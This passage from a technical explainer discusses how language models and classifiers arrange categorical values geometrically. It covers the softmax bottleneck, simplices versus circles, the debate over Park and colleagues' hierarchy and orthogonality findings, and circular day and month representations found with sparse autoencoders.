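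Zucchet and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which allows a limited error in every activation vector and requires the resulting probabilities to be only approximately right. They draw the weight vectors at random instead of placing them on a curve. With high probability, every choice of m values then has an activation vector of length 1 that gives those values equal scores, higher than all the others by a gap of order 1/√m. The number of dimensions needed is of order m log(k/m), so it now depends on k, but only logarithmically. The error that the construction tolerates also shrinks roughly as 1/√m.

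They also trained small language models on artificial text whose true next-word probabilities they knew. Wider activation vectors improved predictions a lot where many next words were plausible, but hardly at all where only one was. More training steps or more parameters improved both kinds of prediction about equally. These results fit the idea that ambiguous predictions need more dimensions, but the experiment does not test whether the threshold is exactly 2m.

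### The softmax bottleneck

The most demanding output task is to be able to produce every possible probability distribution over the k values. A distribution with no zero probabilities is determined by k − 1 log ratios, log(p₁/pₖ) to log(pₖ₋₁/pₖ), which can vary independently. In a softmax model, each log ratio is the difference between two scores, so it is a linear function of the activation vector, plus a constant if the scores include bias terms. If the activation vector has r dimensions, r must be at least k − 1 for the log ratios to vary independently.

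*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) applies this kind of argument to whole language models. The logarithms of the tokens' true probabilities form a matrix with one row for every context and one column for every token in the vocabulary. A model's scores form a matrix of the same shape. This second matrix is the product of a matrix of activation vectors and a matrix of weight vectors, so its rank is at most r.

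The two matrices can differ, because adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. But such additions change the rank by at most 1, so if the true matrix's rank exceeds r by more than 1, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however powerful its earlier layers are. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. For arbitrary distributions over k values, k − 1 dimensions are enough, because subtracting each row's last entry from the whole row turns the last column into zeros. Zucchet and colleagues cite the bottleneck as requiring k dimensions.

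The bottleneck's effect on real language depends on the rank of the true matrix, which no one can measure. Yang and colleagues suggested that this rank is high, possibly as high as the vocabulary size of about 100,000, while models at the time used a few hundred dimensions. They computed several softmax distributions for each context and averaged them. The logarithm of this average is not linear in the activation vectors, so the rank limit no longer applies. Averaging the activation vectors before applying a single softmax would keep the limit.

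On Penn Treebank, a standard test text, their model reached a perplexity of 47.69 (lower is better) with slightly fewer parameters than the best earlier model, which reached 51.1. The gain is consistent with a bottleneck, though averaging several distributions changes other things about a model besides its rank.

The 2m result makes the bottleneck look less severe for distributions concentrated on a few tokens. In principle, the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small are enough to divide nearly all the probability equally among any 384 tokens, however large the vocabulary. The shares can also be unequal, because the weight vectors of any m values on the moment curve are linearly independent as long as no tⱼ is zero. For any m scores we choose, some vector therefore gives the m values those scores. Adding that vector to βh, the activation vector multiplied by β, sets the ratios between the m probabilities,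 and a large enough β still leaves almost no probability for the other values. All of this assumes perfect activation vectors.

### Nearly perpendicular vectors

A network may need only that the values be clearly distinct, not that they follow any particular grouping or distribution. We can express this by giving every value a unit vector and requiring that no two have a cosine above some fixed limit, such as 0.5. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, prove that the number of dimensions needed for a requirement of this kind grows as log k. They were studying how many extra dimensions a model needs to keep many languages apart, but their argument applies equally to the values of a category.

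The lower bound comes from counting caps on a sphere. If every two vectors are at least an angle θ apart, caps of angular radius θ/2 around the vectors do not overlap, so together they cover at most the whole sphere. In r dimensions, each cap covers at least a share of order sin(θ/2)ʳ⁻¹/√r, so the number of caps grows at most exponentially with r. Therefore, r must grow at least as fast as log k.

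For the other direction, we keep adding vectors at least θ apart until no more fit. Caps of radius θ around these vectors then cover the sphere, because any uncovered point could be added as another vector. If θ is less than 90 degrees, each cap covers an exponentially small share of the sphere, so there must be exponentially many caps. Bafna and colleagues apply this argument within one part of the sphere because they also want the vectors for different languages to stay fairly close together.

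Their numerical example fits 7,000 vectors into 30 dimensions with all cosines between 0.9 and 0.99. The cosines are so high because every vector has the same large component in one dimension, which acts as an offset. The other 29 dimensions tell the vectors apart, and the cosines within those dimensions only need to stay between −0.82 and 0.82. If we draw two directions at random in 29 dimensions, the probability that their cosine falls outside these limits is about 3.3 in 100 million. The 7,000 vectors form 24.5 million pairs, so the probability that at least one pair falls outside the limits is at most 0.82. Because this is less than 1, some draw must keep every pair within the limits.

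Bafna and colleagues also describe recent results on document retrieval, where a query vector must give m relevant documents higher scores than all the others. If the coordinates can be arbitrarily precise, 2m + 1 dimensions are enough for a collection of any size. If each coordinate has a fixed number of digits, the dimension has to grow with the logarithm of the collection's size.

### What the saving costs in noise tolerance

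Packing the values into fewer dimensions brings them closer together, so a smaller disturbance can turn one into another. To compare arrangements fairly, we can give every value a unit vector and use the same vector as its readout weights. The right value then scores 1, and the closest wrong value scores the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

On a circle, the gap between these scores is 1 − cos(2π/k). On a regular simplex, the cosine between any two values is −1/(k − 1), so the gap is k/(k − 1). The table also gives the tolerated shift, which is half the distance between neighbouring values. A disturbance of the activation vector must be longer than this to change which value scores highest.

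| k | Gap on a circle | Tolerated shift on a circle | Gap on a simplex | Tolerated shift on a simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.377 | 0.434 | 1.167 | 0.764 |
| 12 | 0.134 | 0.259 | 1.091 | 0.739 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.031 | 1.010 | 0.711 |

The score gap exaggerates how much worse the circle is than the simplex. For 100 values, the simplex's gap is about 500 times as large as the circle's, but the shift it tolerates is only about 23 times as large. Neighbouring values on a circle have nearly the same weight vectors, so a disturbance changes both scores by nearly the same amount. For 100 values on a straight line from −1 to 1, the tolerated shift would be only 0.01.

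Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every dimension disturbs the activation vector. With seven values, this noise causes the wrong value to be read out about 3% of the time on a circle and less than 0.1% of the time on a simplex. With 100 values, the error rates are about 88% and less than 2%. The circle that Engels and colleagues found for the days of the week is therefore reasonable for seven values, but a circle would work poorly for 100 unless the noise were very small.

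Longer vectors also widen the score gap, but a circle needs much longer ones than a simplex. For the softmax to give the right value a probability of 99%, β (or equivalently, the product of the weight and activation vectors' lengths) must be about 14 for seven values on a circle and 5.5 on a simplex. For 100 values, it must be about 2,700 on a circle and 9 on a simplex. Longer activation vectors make noise of a fixed size less harmful, but longer weight vectors don't, because they multiply the noise as much as the signal.

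No arrangement of k unit vectors has a larger gap than the simplex. The squared length of their sum is k plus the sum of the cosines over all k(k − 1) ordered pairs. A squared length can't be negative, so the average cosine is at least −1/(k − 1), and some pair must have a cosine at least that high. An arrangement reaches this limit only if every pair has the same cosine, which makes all the distances equal and requires k − 1 dimensions.

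But most of the simplex's noise tolerance is available in far fewer dimensions. Twelve values, such as the months, can sit at the corners of an icosahedron in three dimensions. The gap is 0.553 and the tolerated shift is 0.526, about twice the shift that the circle allows. Seven dimensions can hold 126 vectors with no cosine above 0.5 between any two, so 100 values can tolerate a shift of 0.5. In 50 dimensions, the 100 values can form 50 pairs of opposite vectors, each pair perpendicular to all the others, which raises the tolerated shift to 0.707. The full simplex uses 49 more dimensions and tolerates a shift of 0.711.

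## Do language models use all k − 1 dimensions for a category?

Image classifiers come close to using all k − 1 dimensions in their last layer. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho trained three types of image classifier on seven standard datasets, and kept training long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on their training images. They recorded the activation vectors just before the output and saw four changes. The vectors for each class clustered around their class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and a cosine of −1/(k − 1) between any two, which put them close to the corners of a regular simplex. The output weights for each class lined up with its class mean, and the network's prediction became the class with the nearest mean. They called this pattern neural collapse.

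The evidence for language models is harder to interpret. Researchers have found simplices in them too, but the same shapes appear for lists of random words.

### Why classifiers arrive at a regular simplex

The usual training penalty explains the shape. Let hᵢ be the activation vector for class i and wⱼ the output weights for class j, and let all classes be equally common. For an input of class i, the cross-entropy penalty is

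log(1 + Σ exp((wⱼ − wᵢ)·hᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the k − 1 wrong classes. This stays above zero even when the right class already has the highest score, so training keeps widening the gap between the right score and the wrong ones. Longer vectors would widen it without limit, but training usually includes weight decay, a pressure towards small weights.

Once the lengths are limited, the penalty depends on how the vectors are arranged. The exponential function curves upwards, so for a given average gap the penalty is lowest when all the wrong classes have the same score. The average gap for class i is k/(k − 1) times (wᵢ − w̄)·hᵢ, where w̄ is the average of the k weight vectors. For fixed total squared lengths, the sum of these products over all classes is largest when wᵢ − w̄ is the same positive multiple of hᵢ for every class. The vectors hᵢ then add up to zero, because the differences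 wᵢ − w̄ do. Equal wrong scores also mean that every pair of the vectors hᵢ has the same dot product. The vectors hᵢ must therefore form a regular simplex, since no other arrangement has both properties.

Varying the activation vectors within a class can't lower the penalty either, because the penalty is convex in the activation vector. The argument assumes that the earlier layers can produce any activation vectors and d is at least k − 1.

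### More tokens than dimensions

A language model is also a kind of classifier, with one class for each token that could come next. But Gemma-2B, the main model in the experiments by Park and colleagues, has 256,000 tokens and an activation vector of only 2,048 numbers. A simplex with a corner for every token would need 255,999 dimensions, so it can't fit in the model's activation space. That space can still hold 256,000 unit vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another, with a typical cosine (the root mean square over all pairs) as low as about 0.022.

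Language models also don't meet other conditions for neural collapse. Several tokens could reasonably follow "The museum is closed on", so the activation vector has no single class to collapse onto. Some tokens are far more common than others, and language models still make many wrong predictions when training ends.

A category such as an animal's class is different in that its values are groups of tokens and k is small. With four groups, a tetrahedron fits easily in 2,048 dimensions. But the argument about the training penalty gives no direct reason to expect a tetrahedron, because the model never has to choose between the groups "mammal" and "bird" themselves.

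### A definition based on output probabilities

Park and colleagues (ICLR 2025) study only a language model's last step, the softmax over token scores. Each token has a weight vector in this step, called its unembedding vector.

In "The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models", a vector represents a yes-or-no feature such as "animal" if adding any positive multiple of it to the activation vector makes animal words more likely and meets two other conditions. The addition must not affect causally separable features, meaning those that can vary freely alongside "animal", such as the language of the output. It also must not affect distinctions within the category, such as the relative probability of a mammal and a bird.

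Adding the animal vector ℓ must make animal words more likely without favouring cats over dogs. The log ratio of the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" is the difference between their scores, so adding ℓ changes it by the dot product of ℓ with the difference between the two unembedding vectors. That product must be zero. The same holds for any two animal words, so they all have the same dot product with ℓ, and by the same argument all other words share a lower one. Subtracting a fixed vector from every unembedding vector leaves the softmax unchanged, so we can choose one that makes the lower value zero.

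The result also gives the vector a length as well as a direction. Park and colleagues choose the length so that every animal word projects exactly onto the tip of the animal vector, while every other word projects onto the origin. They can then add and subtract such vectors. For example, adding the bird vector minus the mammal vector raises the probability of birds relative to mammals without affecting other features. They expect the projections in a trained model to scatter narrowly around the two values rather than match them exactly.

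### Whitening

Lengths and angles depend on the choice of coordinates, which the model's output doesn't determine. If we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every activation vector by the inverse of A's transpose, the dot products between unembedding and activation vectors stay the same, and so do the output probabilities.

Park and colleagues want coordinates in which causally separable features are perpendicular. They call the dot product in these coordinates the causal inner product, and they estimate it by whitening the unembedding vectors:

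g = Σ^(−1/2)(w − w̄),

where w is a token's unembedding vector, w̄ is the average over the vocabulary, and Σ is the covariance matrix. This moves the centre of the cloud of tokens to the origin and rescales the space until the cloud is equally wide in every direction. If the tokens vary three times as much horizontally as vertically, for instance, whitening shrinks the horizontal axis by a factor of three relative to the vertical one. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are 37 degrees apart, then become perpendicular.

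One reason to expect this to work is that, after whitening, the dot product of two feature vectors equals the covariance of their readings on a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. Two features are therefore perpendicular exactly when their readings are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Being uncorrelated is a plausible substitute for varying freely, though it isn't the same thing.

### Polytopes and hierarchies

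For a category with k values, Park and colleagues form the convex hull of the values' vectors, which is a polytope. They prove that this polytope is a simplex with k − 1 dimensions if the model can produce every probability distribution over the k values. If three of the vectors lay on a line, for example, moving along that line could not make the third value more likely without changing the ratio of the other two values' probabilities.

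An arbitrary list such as "dog", "sandwich" and "running" nearly always meets this condition, which they offer as one possible way to tell a natural category from an arbitrary list. The relative probabilities of these three words depend on two differences between unembedding vectors. Unless those differences are parallel, we can choose any ratios and some activation vector will produce them. The same is true of almost any list with fewer words than there are dimensions. The theorem also doesn't show that the distances between vertices are equal, so the simplex need not be regular.

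The paper's other main result is that a subcategory's vector equals its parent category's vector plus a perpendicular vector. Let a be the vector for "animal" and m the vector for "mammal". Adding m − a makes mammals more likely relative to other animals. If a had a component along m − a, adding a would also change the share of mammals among animals, which the definition rules out. So a and m − a are perpendicular.

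The same is true of birds. Subtracting one statement from the other shows that the difference between "bird" and "mammal" is perpendicular both to a and to the difference between "animal" and "plant". With three nested categories, the step from the first to the second is perpendicular to the step from the second to the third. The simplex for classes of animal therefore occupies different dimensions from the simplex one level up.

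### Tests on WordNet

To test these predictions, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, because a plain average of the word vectors gave noisier projections.

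They first checked whether such vectors exist. They fitted each noun vector to 70% of the category's words and projected the other 30% onto it. On a scale where the tip of the vector is 1, the held-out words averaged close to 1 for most categories, and random words averaged close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out words also fell to about 0. This is good evidence that the words of a WordNet category have something in common in Gemma's output layer.

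The researchers then calculated the effect of adding the difference between two parent categories, scaled to a standard length, to an activation vector. The table gives the average change in the log ratio between words from the two parents and between words from two of their subcategories, with the standard deviation over word pairs.

| Difference added | Change between parents | Subcategories compared | Change between subcategories |
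|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170, while the average balance between mammals and reptiles hardly changes. But the standard deviation of 1.22 corresponds to a factor of about 3.4, so the vector is far from neutral between a given mammal and a given reptile. The vectors were also computed from all the words, including those compared here. The changes are dot products with unembedding vectors and are the same in every context, so the table describes the unembedding matrix, not the behaviour of a running model.

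The evidence for the simplex itself comes from two plots. Park and colleagues generated lists of mammals, birds, fish and other classes with ChatGPT and checked them by hand, because WordNet divides animals into unfamiliar groups such as chordates. In the plots, the words for mammals, birds and fish gather near the corners of a triangle, and adding reptiles gives a tetrahedron. But the researchers built the space for each plot from the category's own vectors. The plots can therefore show whether the words gather at the corners, but not that the category uses fewer than k − 1 dimensions, unless the vectors happen to line up.

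Across the WordNet hierarchy, the cosine between a parent's vector and the step from parent to child was close to zero, which supports orthogonality. Results for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B were similar. When the researchers centred Gemma's unembedding vectors but didn't whiten them, the cosines moved away from zero.

### Random words form simplices too

Critics reran the published code on five made-up categories of about a hundred unrelated words each, and these still formed a simplex, just as the animals had. When they replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with random numbers, as in an untrained model, the animal categories still formed polytopes with nearly perpendicular vectors.

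Much of this happens because the space has so many dimensions. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, and the averages of arbitrary groups nearly always span k − 1 dimensions, as in the earlier example with dice rolls. One reader who repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also got simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animals. So the size of the simplex may distinguish real categories from random ones, even though its dimension doesn't.

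Perpendicular hierarchy levels can be just as uninformative. For example, a vocabulary might have six tokens whose vectors, a to f, are perpendicular and have length 1. If a, b and c form an arbitrary group, the length rule above makes the group's vector (a + b + c)/3. Its dot products with a and with itself are both ⅓, so the step from the group to a is perpendicular to the group's vector. The same is true of any grouping. Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its tokens can't all be perpendicular, but the critics argued that near-perpendicular vectors would satisfy the theorem well enough to pass the tests.

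The critics also objected that joy and sadness appeared roughly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Park and colleagues answered that the critics' plot did not include a vector estimated for joy. When Park and colleagues estimated one, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, so the two were slightly similar. They also argued that a context can make both joy words and sadness words more likely.

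The expectation that joy and sadness should have opposite vectors seems mistaken. In whitened coordinates, the angle between two feature vectors reflects the correlation of their readings over the whole vocabulary, and most words are neither joyful nor sad. If joy words and sadness words each made up 0.1% of the vocabulary and did not overlap, exact readings of the two would have a correlation of −0.001. The critics are right that subtracting the joy vector in these coordinates won't produce sadness; one also has to add the sadness vector.

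### What shuffling and splitting the words can show

After the criticism, Park and colleagues added stronger controls to their paper. In one, they replaced each category's true parent with a random category, and the cosine between the random parent and the step from it to the child moved far from zero. We should expect this from unrelated vectors. If two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the step from one to the other has a cosine of −0.71 with the vector it starts from. High dimension alone therefore doesn't bring the cosine near zero, because the child's vector also has to contain the whole of the parent's.

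Shared words alone can produce a cosine near zero, as the six-token example shows. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors, the "mammal" words became a random subset of a random set of "animal" words, and the cosine stayed near zero.

They therefore repeated the test with a separate random 70% of each category's words, so that many of the words used to compute the mammal vector were no longer used for the animal vector. The cosine fell to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones.

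A rough calculation reproduces the fall. Suppose the shuffled words are perpendicular unit vectors, each category's vector is the average of its words, and the parent has N words and the child N/2. With all the words included, the dot product of the child's and parent's vectors and the parent's squared length are both 1/N, so the child's vector minus the parent's is perpendicular to the parent's. With separate 70% samples, the dot product is still 1/N on average, but the parent's squared length rises to 1/(0.7N) because its vector averages fewer words. The cosine between the difference and the parent's vector then falls from zero to about −0.24.

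Real animal words avoid this because they share a component, and any large sample of them gives nearly the same estimate of it. Random sets of words don't pass the split-data test, so passing it is evidence that animal words have something in common in the output layer, and that mammal words have it to about the same degree as animal words in general.

The controls address the criticism of orthogonality better than the criticism of the simplex. Park and colleagues responded to the simplex criticism by saying that their contribution was to give the vectors a length, from which polytopes follow, and that the words for each value should cluster at a corner. They acknowledged that the words are somewhat spread out in practice. So their distinctive prediction is that words for the same value lie close together, and counting k − 1 dimensions does not test this.

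### Any simplex can become a regular one

A regular simplex is no more impressive than an irregular one, because a change of coordinates can turn any simplex into any other with the same number of corners. Let the corners of the two be p₁ to pₖ and q₁ to qₖ. The steps p₂ − p₁ to pₖ − p₁ are linearly independent, and so are the steps q₂ − q₁ to qₖ − q₁, so there is an invertible linear map that sends each pᵢ − p₁ to qᵢ − q₁. Subtracting p₁, applying this map and adding q₁ moves each pᵢ to qᵢ.

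A needle-thin tetrahedron and a regular one are therefore the same figure in different coordinates. A language model's final layer gives the same output in either coordinate system, so the model's predictions provide no reason to prefer one. But an invertible change of coordinates preserves the number of dimensions, so it can't turn seven points on a circle into the corners of a six-dimensional simplex.

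Calling a simplex regular is therefore meaningful only if there is a reason to choose a particular inner product. Training provides that reason for image classifiers, because weight decay penalizes the ordinary squared length of the weights. The argument for neural collapse relies on this limit on their length. The regular simplex is then the solution that has the smallest penalty in the coordinates that weight decay uses.

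Whitening, by contrast, can make an irregular simplex regular. If the k class means of a category form any simplex, whitening them using only those means always produces a regular one. The whitened means form the rows of a matrix M with k rows and k − 1 columns. Centring makes each column sum to zero, and whitening makes MᵀM equal to k times the identity matrix. MMᵀ therefore has k − 1 on its diagonal and −1 everywhere else, so all the means have the same length and any two have a cosine of −1/(k − 1).

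Park and colleagues whiten with the covariance matrix of the whole vocabulary, so their categories don't automatically come out regular. But the angles they measure still depend on counting every token once, however rare. Weighting tokens by their frequency in text would change the covariance matrix and therefore the angles.

### Word co-occurrence

In Gemma's output layer, a category with a few values almost certainly spans k − 1 dimensions, but so would a random list of words. Real categories differ from random lists in that their words share components, and subcategories add to the components of their parent categories. Nava and Wyart (2026) offer a simple explanation in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*.

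Nava and Wyart begin with word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on which words appear near it in text. The dot product of two vectors roughly measures how much more often the words occur together than they would by chance. They found that this excess falls with the distance between the two words in WordNet's tree, approximately as 1.967 × exp(−1.235 × distance).

They then built artificial word vectors from this formula alone and applied the split-data test. The steps from parent to child were nearly perpendicular to the parents, as in Gemma, while random parents gave cosines far from zero. These vectors contained only information about distances in a tree. The orthogonality that Park and colleagues found may therefore be real, but it does not by itself show that the model has a mechanism for handling hierarchies or for changing one feature at a time, since it could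 be a by-product of co-occurrence patterns in the training text.

The formula also predicts which differences are largest. In a small tree of organisms, the first component does not separate any particular groups, the second separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart compared such predictions with Gemma's unembedding vectors for many trees of 15 words, and the leading components matched much better than they did with shuffled words. The match held with and without whitening, so the critics' objection applies less to it than to the cosines. However, their theory describes word2vec, and they have not extended it to how a language model learns.

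In this idealized model, k words with the same parent in the tree use all k − 1 dimensions. The words are all two steps apart, so under the formula any two have a dot product of about 0.17, and each has a dot product of 1.97 with itself. Vectors with equal lengths and equal pairwise dot products form a regular simplex, in this case in the coordinates of word2vec, without whitening. The explanation requires every pair of siblings to co-occur equally often relative to chance, and there is no reason to expect that of values with a natural order, such as the months.

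### The languages of Europe

Language identity is a useful test because some languages are clearly more alike than others. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each of the 28 language pairs, they averaged the differences between the unembedding vectors of words and their translations.

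After whitening, the vectors for pairs with no language in common, such as English to French and German to Spanish, were mostly close to perpendicular. This fits a regular simplex with eight corners, in which any two edges without a shared corner are perpendicular. This pattern would be impossible if the languages lay near a line or a circle, because eight languages can be split into four such pairs, and four vectors can be mutually perpendicular only in four or more dimensions.

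Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that high dimension and whitening also make this result more likely, so they put more weight on the exceptions, which followed known relationships between the languages. For example, the vector from Italian to Portuguese also partly separated French texts from Spanish ones. The four Germanic languages formed a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to a direction for the whole family, and more closely related languages lay closer together.

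The language vectors formed an irregular tetrahedron whose side lengths reflected how similar the languages are. Random vectors would have formed one with nearly equal sides. The irregular tetrahedron still has k − 1 dimensions, but much of the difference between two similar languages may be small enough to disappear in the noise. Adding the language vectors to activations shifted the odds of individual tokens but gave little control over the language of the generated text.

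### Before the output layer

Most of this evidence concerns unembedding vectors, and each token has only one. Park and colleagues note that their whitening method works only at the final layer because it relies on the unembedding matrix. In earlier layers, a word has a different activation vector in every context, and a category's class means are averages over many such vectors.

These differences between contexts vary in direction from word to word. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how far and in which direction each word's activation vector moved between a neutral prompt and prompts about the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general knowledge. Across models and layers, the direction that explained the most variation in these movements accounted for only 7 to 15%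 of it. The movements of abstract words varied more in direction than those of concrete words.

Context moves different words in different ways, so the shape formed by their means can change from one kind of prompt to another. If context moved all the values of a category by the same amount in the same direction, only the offset would change, and the simplex would keep its shape. Because the shape can change, the animal tetrahedron in Gemma's unembedding matrix does not show how many dimensions the same category occupies in the middle of the model, where most of the computation takes place.

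## Why do days and months form circles?

Months follow a cycle in which February is closer to January than to July. People write about them accordingly, which is a reason for neighbouring months to have similar vectors. If the similarity of any two values depends only on the distance between them around the cycle, the class means lie on a set of circles. Engels and colleagues found the largest of these circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

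### Searching for circles

Engels and colleagues searched the models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rather than looking specifically for days and months. SAEs are small networks that learn to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers usually interpret it as one feature with one direction.

A feature that spans a plane fits this scheme badly. If activation vectors lie around a circle, two latents could span the plane, but most points would need both. Training penalizes activating many latents at once, so the SAE instead learns many latents spaced around the circle and activates only the few near each point. Neighbouring latents then have high cosine similarity, so a search for groups of similar latents should find the circle.

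For GPT-2, the researchers sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 groups. For Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 latents from layer 8 to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a group. They then rebuilt the activation vectors using one group at a time and plotted the results along their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which they vary most.

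In GPT-2, one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, another showed the months, and a third showed the years of the twentieth century. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly the group was active, so the shape across all three components is closer to a cone. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

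The researchers looked through about 2,000 groups in Mistral and found no other clear example. But their search is biased towards circles. Neighbouring days on a circle centred on the origin have a cosine of 0.62, and neighbouring months have one of 0.87, so the links between them pass the threshold. The corners of a regular simplex centred on the origin have negative cosines, so the method would never group them. The search therefore can't show whether circles are more common than simplices.

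### Reducible features

Engels and colleagues also wanted to distinguish a feature that needs several dimensions from a combination of simpler features. They call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are for place names. Or the feature may be a mixture, in which b is exactly zero for some share of the inputs and nonzero for the rest.

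A simplex is a mixture. If mammal, bird, reptile and fish are the corners of a tetrahedron, the distance from the face containing the first three is zero for mammals, birds and reptiles and positive for fish, so it is a yes-or-no feature for fish. The remaining triangle splits in the same way into a feature for reptiles and a segment between mammals and birds. The tetrahedron therefore reduces to three one-dimensional features. The researchers' example of a mixture is a one-hot encoding of a dog's breed.

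Taken strictly, the definition also makes seven exact points on a circle reducible, because the line through Monday and Tuesday contains two sevenths of the inputs. In practice, the researchers measure how close a feature is to being a mixture. Their mixture index is

M = max P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²]),

where f is the feature's vector for a random input, and the maximum is over all weight vectors v and constants c. The inequality describes a thin slab around a hyperplane, with a thickness set by ε, which they took to be 0.1. The index is the largest share of inputs that fits into such a slab.

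If the seven days are equally common and there is no noise, a hyperplane can contain six of the seven corners of a simplex, so the index is 6/7, or 86%. A line can contain only two of the seven corners of a heptagon, so the index is 2/7, or 29%. The difference grows with the number of values. It disappears for three values, because three equally spaced points on a circle are also the corners of a regular simplex.

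A second measure, the separability index, is the smallest amount of information that one part carries about the other under any rotation. The researchers computed both measures for planes formed from neighbouring principal components and ranked GPT-2's 1,000 groups by a combined score. The days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. These high ranks match what the researchers saw in the plots, but groups that no one has interpreted also scored high.

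### Three circles in six dimensions

For a cyclic category, the circle and the regular simplex belong to the same family of figures. Suppose the dot product of two days' vectors depends only on how far apart the days are. It is s₀ for a day with itself, s₁ for neighbours, s₂ for days two apart and s₃ for days three apart. The 7 × 7 matrix of these dot products is then circulant, meaning that each row is the one above it shifted by one place.

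The principal axes of a circulant matrix are Fourier waves. To see this, multiply the matrix by the wave cos(2πnj/7), where j numbers the days. Entry i of the result is the sum of s₍|m|₎ cos(2πn(i + m)/7) over m from −3 to 3. When we expand each cosine, the sine terms for m and −m cancel, and what remains is cos(2πni/7) multiplied by

λₙ = s₀ + 2s₁ cos(2πn/7) + 2s₂ cos(4πn/7) + 2s₃ cos(6πn/7).

So the matrix only rescales the wave, and it rescales the matching sine wave by the same factor. Together the two waves define a plane, where day j sits at angle 2πnj/7 on a circle of radius √(2λₙ/7).

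The wave with n = 0 has the same value for every day, so it is part of the offset. The waves with n = 1, 2 and 3 give three circles, and higher values of n repeat them. The three circles have six dimensions in total, which is k − 1. The twelve months give five circles and one extra axis, for a total of eleven dimensions. The value on the extra axis alternates between +1 and −1 from one month to the next.

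Suppose each day has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 with the days one, two and three days away. The formula gives λ₁ = 1.354, λ₂ = 0.542 and λ₃ = 0.304, and the days are arranged as follows.

| Wave | Order of the days around the circle | Radius | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun | 0.62 | 62% |
| n = 2 | Mon, Fri, Tue, Sat, Wed, Sun, Thu | 0.39 | 25% |
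| n = 3 | Mon, Sat, Thu, Tue, Sun, Fri, Wed | 0.29 | 14% |

If all three waves have equal weight, the seven days form a regular simplex. The dot product of two different days, measured from the centre, is then proportional to cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ, where θ is the angle between them on the first circle. This sum is −½ for every such pair, so all the days are the same distance from each other. If only the first wave has weight, the days form a flat heptagon.

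In the example, all three weights are positive, so the seven days span six dimensions and form a simplex. But a plot of the top two principal components shows a perfect heptagon. A researcher who reports a circle and one who counts six dimensions may therefore be describing the same seven points. They may also disagree about reducibility, because without noise the mixture index is 86% in all six dimensions and 29% in the plane of the largest circle. With noise, the conclusion about reducibility depends on whether the smaller circles are large enough to stand out from the noise.

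Finding some plane in which the days form a circle is also weak evidence. Even a regular simplex forms a heptagon when projected onto the right plane, and a linear map trained to send each day to its place on a circle could find that plane. Engels and colleagues provide better evidence by showing that the circle is visible in the top two principal components at many layers, which are found without any such training. In a regular simplex, the plane of the first wave would hold only a third of the variance, no more than any other plane.

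### Calendar arithmetic

A circle would be useful for calendar arithmetic. Adding three days is a rotation by three sevenths of a turn, and continuing past Sunday leads back to Monday. Earlier research had shown that small networks trained only on cyclic addition learn circles and compute with them, so Engels and colleagues tested whether large language models use their circles in the same way.

Llama 3 8B solved 143 of 144 problems about months, such as "Four months from January is", and Mistral 7B solved 125. They did much worse on the 49 problems about days, solving 29 and 31 respectively. Of Mistral's 19 mistakes on the months, 17 were one month too early. GPT-2 has circles for both days and months but solved only 8 of the problems about days and 10 of those about months, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

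For both days and months, the researchers ran the interventions on the circle described earlier. They measured the effect as the original answer's score minus the new answer's score, averaged over 294 interventions for days and 1,584 for months. The circle mattered in both tasks, but the evidence was clearer for days.

The plane found by grouping latents also worked, even though the search had not used these problems. At layer 8 of Mistral, interventions in that plane gave an average score difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted to the task (lower means a stronger shift to the new answer). When the same two planes were used at layer 6, the plane found by grouping latents gave −2.32, while the fitted plane gave 0.03, which is no shift. The fitted plane had apparently adapted to details of layer 8.

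In another test, the researchers placed the activation at many angles and distances from the centre of the circle. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as we would expect if the angle encodes the day.

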